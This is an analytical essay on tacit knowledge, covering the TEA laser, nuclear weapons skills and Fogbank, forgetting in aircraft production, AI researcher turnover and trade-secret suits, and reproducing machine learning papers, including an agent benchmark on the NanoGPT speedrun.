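In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new laser from a Canadian defence laboratory to Britain. The laser works by passing an electric discharge through carbon dioxide. At high pressure, such a discharge usually collapses into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The Canadians avoided this by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis, hence the name "transversely excited atmospheric", or TEA. They had a working laser in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. It was fairly cheap, at £500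 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He asked people at each one for the names of others, then checked the list in several ways, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, and found no more. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

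Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several people had tried. Apart from the Canadian originators, the laboratories had learned from others through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the 12 such links Collins mapped, four involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period. Every laboratory that taught the technique had already built a working laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one.

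A missing detail could be very small. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor wired to the laser's top electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would know to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

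Experts could easily have written down a detail such as the length of a wire, but they often didn't know that it mattered. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory said that only previous experience had let him see why another group's laser worked. It worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Experts could also insist on details that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group tried this and found it impossible. Another British group succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly to shape, as did an American group that used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

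Scientists withheld some details on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist admitted telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Collins later classed such secrets as relational tacit knowledge.

Collins acknowledges that he chose a field likely to illustrate his point, because the technique was new and the skill showed in visible objects. He doesn't claim that building the laser from published sources is impossible. The early articles were so sparse that their failure is weak evidence about what a thorough one could do. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Pinch (2013) questions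 the conclusions that Collins draws from some of his examples.

The delay can be much longer than it was for the laser. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, writes that Western groups succeeded only in the summer of 1999, after years of effort, and blames missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

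### The judgment of weapons designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that, contrary to a common view, nuclear weapons can in a limited sense be uninvented, because the skills needed to make them survive only if people practise them and teach them to successors. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, those skills might die out. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even if copies of the old drawings survived. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

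The 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), takes its first evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and most of the nuclear physics. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

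MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the programs only approximated an explosion. A prediction counted as pretty good if the measured energy came within 25% of it. Designers relied on judgment for the rest, and they said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One of them had tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook and failed. Factories also relied on designers to judge whether a nick or scratch in a component mattered, and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

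These interviewees had a reason to stress judgment, because many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and designers acquired judgment through tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but note that the few laboratory members who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The interviewees had also worked mostly on advanced weapons with small margins for error, and a heavy, crude bomb might require much less judgment.

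The United States has since stopped nuclear testing. Gusterson (2005) describes designers training their successors with simulated tests and trying to understand data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets. But according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, managers at the two laboratories still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgment.

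### Countries that tried to copy the bomb

If drawings were enough, a country that had them should have needed much less time than the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi collected the dates:

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Significant personal contact with earlier designers | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
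| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description and a fairly detailed diagram of it. Yuli Khariton, the head of the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

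Britain had documents, and more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would save Britain from repeating most of the American work. They knew what the parts of the bomb were, but not always how to make them. For example, none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The British team never managed to stop its explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. It also changed the design of the core twice, so the bomb Britain tested was not a copy of the American one.

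Iraq's programme shows that money can only partly replace this experience. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press for shaping explosives. It also had relevant computer programs and a good collection of published research, but it still had no practical bomb design by then. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its best prospect of producing plutonium.

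The dates in the table are weak evidence about design skill. All these countries also had to produce uranium or plutonium, a far larger industrial job than designing the bomb, and some of them had less money or felt less urgency than the wartime Americans. The engineers' own accounts are better evidence. Both the Soviet and British accounts describe long struggles with practical problems that others had already solved.

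### Fogbank

A country can also lose the ability to make something it once made routinely. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 until 1989 and then closed. In 2000 the government decided to make more to refurbish old warheads. According to a 2009 Los Alamos article, summarized in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the warheads, had by then lost almost all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported, also in 2009, that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

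The Los Alamos article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* explains what went wrong with the restart. Engineers built a new plant that was meant to be equivalent to the old one, but its product did not meet the quality requirements. They found that some of the old design records were vague, and that small differences between the old and new equipment mattered. They eventually traced the remaining trouble to a modern cleaning step that removed an impurity from one of the raw materials. The impurity had been present in the original process, and the original makers had not known that Fogbank needed it.

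The first plant had made good Fogbank for 14 years because its raw material happened to contain the right impurity. A retired worker could have described every step of the old process without mentioning that impurity, so better interviews or fuller notes on the workers' skills might not have been enough. Someone would have had to keep samples of the raw material, or record where it came from and how the supplier treated it.

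The Government Accountability Office estimated that the loss cost $69 million and caused a delay of at least a year. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that although officials had used the loss to make a case for designing replacement warheads, the agency only had to put some effort into restoring production. Nuclear Watch is an advocacy group with a stake in that debate, but it is right that the loss was temporary. The new makers also learned something about Fogbank that the original makers had not known.

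### Measuring forgetting at Lockheed

Economists have tried to measure more ordinary losses of expertise. C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studied the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. Factories normally need fewer hours of labour per aircraft as they build more, a pattern called the learning curve. At Lockheed the hours fell at first, but rose again after the company cut production in the mid-1970s. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it predicts hours from the total number of aircraft built, which never goes down.

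Benkard therefore let experience decay. In his model, the stock of experience follows

E_t = δ·E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

where E_t is the stock in month t, counted in aircraft, q_(t−1) is the number built in the month before, and δ is the fraction of the old stock that survives each month. The ordinary learning curve assumes that δ is 1. Benkard estimated it at about 0.96. If production stops for a year, the surviving fraction is 0.96¹², or 0.61, so the factory loses 39% of its experience. Half is gone after about 17 months.

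Because experience decays, a factory also has to keep producing to stay as efficient as it is. At a steady output of q aircraft a month, its stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), or 25q. Suppose a factory has built three aircraft a month for long enough to reach a stock of 75, and then cuts production to one every two months. A year later its stock is down to about 51, even though it has built six more aircraft. If each doubling of experience reduces labour by a fifth, a common rule of thumb for aircraft, each aircraft takes about 13% more labour than before the cut.

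Nobody can observe this stock directly, so Benkard inferred it from labour hours. Those can also rise for other reasons when production falls, for example because a company keeps more workers than it needs or changes the product. Lockheed did introduce a new version of the TriStar, for which its old experience was only partly useful, but Benkard allowed for this and still found forgetting. He found only that Lockheed became less efficient at building the aircraft, not that it lost the ability to build it. The most likely reason is that experienced workers left or moved to other jobs, since the company presumably still had its drawings and instructions.

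Estimates of the rate of forgetting also vary greatly, even for the same industry. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American shipyards in the Second World War kept only about 75% of their experience each month, which would leave 3% after a year. Peter Thompson reanalysed those shipyards in 2007 with better data and found much slower forgetting.

### When a leading scientist dies

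Research depends less on repetition than aircraft production does, so losing one person might matter more. The effect is hard to measure from ordinary departures because people often leave groups that are already in decline. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. They tracked the quality-adjusted publications of each scientist's former co-authors before and after the death.

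The co-authors' output fell by a lasting 5% to 8% on average. The decline was larger for those who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's, and working in the same place mattered less. This suggests that they had lost a source of ideas more than help in the laboratory. But a star scientist also brings grants, introductions and influence with journals, and the average doesn't separate the loss of these from the loss of knowledge. Even if lost knowledge caused the whole decline, the co-authors kept more than nine-tenths of their output.

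### Documents, spies and rediscovery

People later recovered most of the knowledge lost in these cases, and documents helped more than the failures suggest. The engineers at Oak Ridge used the old plant's records, though they were vague, to find out how their own plant differed. Some plants left much fuller records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, reports and welding procedures from Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made most of the plutonium cores still in American weapons.

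Espionage was useful even though it didn't save the Soviet team much experimental work. With Fuchs's data and the official American history, the team was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The most valuable fact, that a bomb could work, was public after Hiroshima. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that knowledge of this fact is very unlikely to disappear, and that people can learn some of the skills from nuclear power stations or from work on conventional explosives. They also note that every country that followed the United States seems to have succeeded in its first test, which counts against a strong claim that outsiders can't learn the craft.

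Rediscovery can be quick. A British and a French laboratory built an improved TEA laser no more than six months after the Canadians. In biology, outsiders often fill the gap left when a star scientist dies. A later study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found that after such a death, collaborators published less in the star's field, but other scientists published markedly more, and their papers were especially likely to be highly cited.

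Losing an expert therefore usually delays a technology and makes it more expensive, but rarely ends it for good. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because nobody can rerun the Soviet programme without Fuchs, or the Fogbank restart with the original staff.

### What software shares with these cases

Some of the things that made the knowledge in these cases hard to write down also apply to model training. One was that the makers didn't know which details mattered. A written procedure contains only what its author thinks to include, so the impurity in Fogbank and the inductance of the transformer went unrecorded. Code avoids much of this problem, because a copied program includes even the settings nobody understands. But a team that runs a published program on its own text, which it has cleaned more thoroughly, could lose something useful without knowing it was there, as the new Fogbank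 plant did.

Physical materials also vary, and working them takes manual skill. Two batches of explosive are never quite the same, and one step in making a warhead component required a worker to notice a metal surface turning shiny and then slightly hazy. Software avoids both problems, because copies of a file are identical and running a program takes no manual skill. But large computing clusters are physical machines, and keeping one running takes experience, as the OPT engineers found.

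Weapons designers also relied on judgment because they could run few tests. Developers of the largest language models have the same problem, as Moonshot did with Muon, so they rely on people who have seen many smaller runs.

A complete training recipe is easier to copy than a laser, but its owner still has to release it, and competition and lack of time discourage sharing in software as much as in laser research. One of the TEA laser's inventors said that requests for talks and visits had stopped development for a year, and AI researchers have no more time than physicists to explain their work to strangers. AI companies also have much more money at stake than the British physics departments that told visitors only part of the truth.

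## Researchers who leave AI laboratories

AI researchers who resign often join a competitor within weeks, so their knowledge stays in the field, though their former employer may lose it. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, usually took their skills out of the field when they retired.

How much a laboratory loses when a researcher leaves depends on where the researcher's knowledge was kept. The laboratory keeps whatever is in code, training logs and internal reports, and the remaining staff can continue the work. Knowledge that was only in the researcher's head moves to the new employer if the new job gives the researcher a chance to use it. Some of it is lost to everyone because it concerned a cluster or an abandoned project that nobody else will work on again. Outsiders can seldom tell how much knowledge was kept, moved or lost, because they see only the models that both companies release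 afterwards. Those models also depend on money, chips and the hundreds of people who stayed, so none of the departures below isolates the effect of the people who moved.

### The authors of the Transformer

The eight Google researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had all left by mid-2024, according to The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. Seven had founded companies, and one had joined OpenAI.

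Google did not lose the Transformer when the eight researchers who developed it left. It had the paper and the code, and it has used the method to build BERT, PaLM and Gemini. OpenAI, Google's most important rival, had the method from the paper several years before any of the eight joined it, and it trained GPT-3 in 2020 without them.

Noam Shazeer's moves are harder to explain this way. At Google, he also published multi-query attention and the SwiGLU function, and other laboratories adopted both from the papers. In the SwiGLU paper, he offered no explanation of why the function works and credited its success to "divine benevolence". Shazeer left in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, and he later said that big companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring him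 back to help lead Gemini. In 2026 he left Google again, for OpenAI.

Google already had everything Shazeer had written there, so it was presumably paying for something else, such as his judgment about which ideas to try. It may also have wanted to keep him away from a rival. After his return, Gemini improved a great deal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led several public rankings in early 2025, while Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models. This suggests that Shazeer had a large effect, although other researchers returned with him, and Google had merged its two AI laboratories the year before his return and was spending heavily on chips.

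### The founding of Anthropic

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research, Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, first author on the paper whose scaling formula Chinchilla corrected. By December 2021 Anthropic had described a model with 52 billion parameters, and it released Claude in March 2023. OpenAI released the programming model Codex in 2021, ChatGPT in 2022, and GPT-4 on the same day as Claude.

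OpenAI evidently kept enough knowledge to continue. It still had GPT-3's code and weights, and most of the paper's 31 authors. It is less clear how much the founders' experience helped Anthropic. Meta's OPT team offers a rough comparison, since it worked mainly from OpenAI's papers and was training a model more than three times the size of Anthropic's that same winter. Meta had far more money, but its engineers still spent two months on repairs. Anthropic didn't publish a logbook, so outsiders can't tell whether its founders' experience helped it avoid similar trouble.

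### Meta's recruits and the moves of 2026

In mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta set up a new division and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for their experience. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites a report of pay packages worth $200 million to $500 million.

Several of Meta's recruits, including Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, had worked on o1 at OpenAI. DeepSeek had published a working method for training reasoning models months earlier, so Meta didn't need to pay for the basic idea. The recruits could still have known a lot that DeepSeek's paper didn't contain, such as which methods OpenAI had tried and dropped.

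OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Meta released no successor to Llama 4 before the end of the year. Neither is good evidence about the recruits, because a large model takes many months to plan and train. Most of the work on GPT-5 must have come before they left, and a new team at Meta could hardly have finished a flagship model by December. In October Meta also cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Several of the recruits soon left Meta, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

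Axios also reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic the same month Shazeer left for OpenAI. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded start-up, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. It is too early to judge these moves by what the companies have released since.

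High turnover is not new at OpenAI. The Economist quotes an estimate that about half of the roughly 100 AI experts OpenAI had hired since 2016 had left by mid-2024. A few months later, OpenAI announced o1. A laboratory can evidently lose many of its early experts and still produce something important, though nobody knows what OpenAI would have produced if they had stayed.

### What a hire is worth on average

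Wang and colleagues looked for an average effect in over 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They classed about 1.2 million people as AI workers because their job titles or descriptions contained terms such as "machine learning". They then traced these workers' moves into 3,502 public companies, 2,189 of which had hired at least one of them.

For each company and year, they calculated an "AI pool", which measures how much AI work went on at the places its AI recruits came from:

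AI pool = Σᵢ pᵢ · (AI workersᵢ / all workersᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits over the previous five years who came from employer i. Suppose a company hired three AI workers from an employer where 10% of the staff did AI work, and one from an employer where 2% did. Its AI pool is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%.

They then estimated how sales vary with the pool among companies with the same capital, materials and labour in the same industry and year. The coefficient was 0.005. Since sales and the pool are both in logarithms, doubling the pool is associated with about 0.35% more sales. When they added a similar measure for recruits in other information technology (IT) jobs, the coefficient fell to 0.002, or about 0.14% more sales for a doubling.

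The paper's main claim, that the gain from AI hiring is two to three times as large as the gain from IT hiring, holds only after adjusting for the number of workers. Wang and colleagues estimate the raw effect at about 0.5%, much smaller than the 2% to 3% in earlier studies of IT. But AI workers made up about 0.2% of the workforce, compared with 2% for IT workers. Dividing each effect by the matching share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT. This adjustment may not be fair, because the coefficient describes the effect of a percentage change in the pool, not of one more worker.

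Successful companies may also find it easier to recruit from employers with a lot of AI. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly the recruits' home states enforced non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a rival. Strict enforcement makes hiring harder but shouldn't otherwise affect the new employer's sales. The estimate stayed positive, at 0.007, which is some support for a real effect, though states with lax enforcement, especially California, also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without companies based in California, but that analysis still included workers who came from there.

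They also report that the gain comes mainly from recruits whose former employers had flat hierarchies. When they included flatness in the calculation, the AI pool no longer had a significant effect. But they define flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, and count at most 12 levels, so a very large company will tend to score as flat. The result may partly reflect the size of the former employer.

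Most of the companies in the study don't develop frontier models. The average company had 16 AI workers, and OpenAI and Anthropic can appear only as former employers because they are private. An insurer that hires someone to build a fraud detector may need quite different knowledge from a laboratory that hires someone to stabilize a training run. The study also measures only what the new employer gains, so it can't show whether the old one lost anything.

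### From universities to companies

Universities have lost researchers to companies on a larger scale. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, and about as many stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford figures cited by The Economist.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a study based on the OpenAlex catalogue of publications, finds that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. After the move, their papers tended to be less novel and have less impact. Companies may be putting talented people on narrower problems, or these researchers may be doing their best work in private, since companies now publish less of it. If companies recruit researchers just after an unusually successful paper, the researchers' next few papers will probably look worse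 wherever they work.

The effect on the field's written record is much the same, because knowledge that a professor would have published now often stays inside a company. But a researcher who needs thousands of chips to test an idea may learn things at a company that no university could have paid to find out.

### What the law lets a researcher take

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, where non-compete agreements are void. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), the state extended this rule in 2024 to cover agreements signed elsewhere and let employees sue over them.

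In some states, an employer can ask a court to keep a former employee out of a new job by arguing that the person couldn't do it without using the old employer's secrets. California courts reject this argument, known as inevitable disclosure. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026) describes a company that tried to make the argument through a clinical psychologist, who would have testified that a former vice president "cannot do anything but use" what he knew. The judge excluded the testimony.

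The employer's remaining option is a trade secret claim. It has to identify specific information that is valuable because it is secret, and show that it took reasonable steps to protect it and that somebody wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. An employee's general skill and experience don't count as trade secrets. In one case that IPWatchdog describes, an engineer had emailed confidential documents to himself before leaving, and the court upheld an order against both him and his new employer. In another, a company had sued two former officers mainly because it feared their competition, and it had to pay $1.6 million in legal fees.

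Courts deciding what a departing researcher may take draw a line close to Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. A researcher who leaves with a folder of training logs is at legal risk, but skill at reading loss curves, built up over ten years, is fairly safe to take. Specific facts that a researcher remembers, such as which settings made a run diverge, are harder to classify.

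### Knowledge of what failed

Lawyers call secret knowledge of what doesn't work a negative trade secret. Mar and Pardini (2022), in *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*, say that it is generally protectable in California but hard to classify as either the company's property or the employee's experience. An influential 1939 summary of American law required a secret to be in use, which ruled out failures. According to Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), a 1979 model statute included them. Courts often want these secrets described in more detail, and in 2019 a California court found a claim to "positive and negative learnings" too vague.

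In the best-known case, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused Uber of using secrets that a former Waymo engineer had taken. Courthouse News' *Worker Mobility & Trade Secrets Still at Odds After Waymo-Uber War* reports that one of the eight alleged secrets was knowledge of approaches that didn't work, which Waymo said had cost $50 million to acquire. The companies settled in 2018 for $245 million in Uber stock, so the court never decided whether that knowledge belonged to Waymo or was part of the engineer's skill.

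James Pooley, a trade secret expert, told Courthouse News that more than 90% of research money goes to finding out what doesn't work, and asked why a company would spend it if a competitor could get the answers by hiring somebody. Orly Lobel, a law professor, replied that making people forget what doesn't work is wasteful. Uber's lawyer gave the example of an engineer who knows from an old job that a surgical robot will injure a nerve if it moves left, and whose new boss unknowingly asks for one that does. Some judges have also been reluctant to make employees forget. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, cites an Oregon court that rejected the idea that companies could make an employee "wipe clean the slate of their memory."

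Pooley's argument is reasonable for a $50 million research programme, but such a rule seems hard to enforce in model training. A new recruit who says "we tried that and it diverged" may save an employer a run costing millions of dollars. The recruit transfers no files, and the old employer will probably never find out. Courthouse News notes that companies don't sue over negative information alone, because it is too hard to prove or even detect.

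Jones Day advises companies to keep detailed records of failed experiments, since a legal claim is more likely to succeed when documents support it. A better reason to keep the records is probably that the engineers who stay would have them too.

### The suits against OpenAI

Companies filed 1,552 trade secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to figures in Mondaq. Most did not involve AI laboratories, but one directly concerned how these laboratories hire.

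In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other secrets when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI then focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had allegedly revealed reinforcement learning techniques for its Grok 4 model in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters.

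Lin dismissed this version in June without letting xAI amend it. She found that xAI hadn't adequately supported its claim that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. Even if Li had revealed some, she found, merely listening didn't count as acquiring them. She also warned that xAI's approach could expose employers to liability whenever they ask about a candidate's past work. In July, xAI gave notice of an appeal and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight revs up*.

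If xAI had got further, it would have had to show that a particular file or method had shaped some part of a rival's model, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* considers perhaps a harder problem. The model's weights wouldn't show this, so the evidence would have to come from OpenAI's own code, logs and messages.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices, not model training. Apple alleges that a former engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving, and that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. At a hearing in October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to issue an order against OpenAI, which then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly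 taken from Apple*. OpenAI countersued in late November, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's plans through an employee who had returned to Apple. Apple denied this, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*. No court has yet decided whether either company stole anything.

### Does turnover speed up the field?

California's ban on non-competes is the usual example of turnover helping a whole industry. Wang and colleagues cite a 2006 study that linked the ban to more job changes in the computer industry and to the growth of Silicon Valley. The law professor Laura Pedraza-Farina argues, in work that Courthouse News describes, that research goes much faster when people at competing companies share their false starts, so that nobody has to repeat them. Pooley replies that Silicon Valley has also thrived since California began to protect negative secrets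 in 1984. Both argue from Silicon Valley, which is very unusual, and neither can show how it would have developed under other rules.

Axios argues that turnover is harmful because research programmes depend on trust and long-lasting teams, and frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. This is plausible, and it resembles what happened to the co-authors of eminent life scientists who died. But Axios gives no measurements of the harm, and nobody seems to have measured it at AI laboratories.

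These claims are compatible, because the old employer bears most of the disruption while other companies get most of the benefit. The size of the benefit depends on how soon the new employer would have learned the same thing anyway. A rival that hired one of o1's developers on the day the model was announced would have learned the basic method only about four months before DeepSeek's paper came out. Someone who knows the results of a hundred expensive failed runs could save a rival much more time, since companies rarely publish such results.

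Whether a move adds to progress or only redistributes it also matters for forecasts. The field moves faster if a researcher saves the new laboratory some experiments, or gets chips and freedom there that the old one refused. If two laboratories exchange people of similar ability and each spends months training the newcomers, the field may lose a little, although either company might catch up with the other.

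## Rebuilding results from papers: what the written description leaves out

A laboratory that can't hire the people behind a method has to work from what they published. Researchers have tested how well this works by trying to rebuild published results and counting the successes. *Position* (2026), a paper on research standards, follows a common definition under which a result is reproducible if an independent team can obtain it with the original authors' code and data. But rerunning the original code shows little about whether the paper was complete. To test that, the independent team has to write new code from the paper's description alone.

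### Attempts by people

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers published between 1984 and 2017. He worked alone, without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%). He succeeded more often with papers that were readable and listed their settings, and less often with papers that had many equations per page. He reproduced papers with detailed pseudocode (an outline of a program in half-formal language) about as often as papers with none.

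Emailing the authors made a large difference. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied to his questions, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 85% and 4%. Much of the missing knowledge was probably relational in Collins's sense, since an email was enough to pass it on. *Position* describes this result as an increase in reproducibility to 85%, but that figure covers only the papers whose authors replied.

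Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think 63.5% is probably too high, because Raff chose papers relevant to his own software library and gained experience with similar methods as he went. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware, including DeepMind's paper on its Go program AlphaGo. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They reproduced, at least partly, six of the seven papers with shared code and data, and they reproduced five of the 15 with only shared data.

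The team used a generous standard, counting a paper as a partial success if just one experiment matched, and it finished every experiment for only three papers. Released code isn't always usable either. Three other studies that Gundersen and colleagues cite ran the original code and could repeat only 25% to 32% of the results.

They also recorded what was missing or wrong in each case:

| Problem | Papers affected | Of these, not reproduced |
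|---|---|---|
| The data found online didn't match the description | 5 | 5 |
| No account of how the authors divided the data for training and testing | 4 | 4 |
| The authors didn't share their processed version of the data | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Missing settings | 6 | 2 |
| Random seeds not specified | 4 | 0 |

Half of the 22 attempts failed overall. Attempts with missing settings did not fail noticeably more often than that, while those with poorly described data nearly always failed, plausibly because a reader can try several learning rates but can't guess which examples somebody removed. The numbers are very small, though, and Raff found that listing the settings did help. The last row is also misleading, because the team could notice missing seeds only in papers that came with code, and it reproduced nearly all of those anyway.

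### One improvement, described in several ways

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun many times and varied only the description. In each task, the agent gets the program behind one record and has to make it as fast as the next record. The first 21 records give 20 such steps, and the benchmark uses all of them except the PyTorch upgrade, for a total of 19 tasks.

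The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_next)

Here t_old is the training time of the program the agent starts from, t_next is the time of the next human record, and t_agent is the time the agent achieves. In the step that introduced FlexAttention, for example, the record fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. An agent that cut the time to 6.5 minutes would score 0.7/2.17, or 0.32. An agent that changed nothing would score 0, and one that beat the human record would score more than 1.

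The agent had either no hint or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a text description of what changed and why, and a short paper with an abstract and formulas. Zhao and colleagues tested six hint conditions, four models and five search methods on 19 tasks, running each combination three times, for a total of 6,840 runs. In each run the agent could write and test up to 20 versions of the program.

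Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The results with hints, as ranges across the five search methods, were as follows:

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Text | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Pseudocode and text | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
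| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode was clearly the best single hint for o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and wrote programs that crashed.

These scores depend on the model as much as on the description it reads. Zhao and colleagues had asked for the pseudocode to appear in the short paper too, so missing information can't be the main reason o3-mini scored lower with the paper. They suspect that the model handles long inputs poorly. FlexAttention was so new that it might not have been in the models' training data, but when the researchers added its developers' explanation and examples, o3-mini's score on that step fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

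The hints weren't perfect either. DeepSeek-R1 drafted them from the code and the researchers checked and edited them, but the text hint for the first task still describes a rise in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as a threefold increase. Papers written by people might be better or worse than these hints, so the results are weak evidence about real papers.

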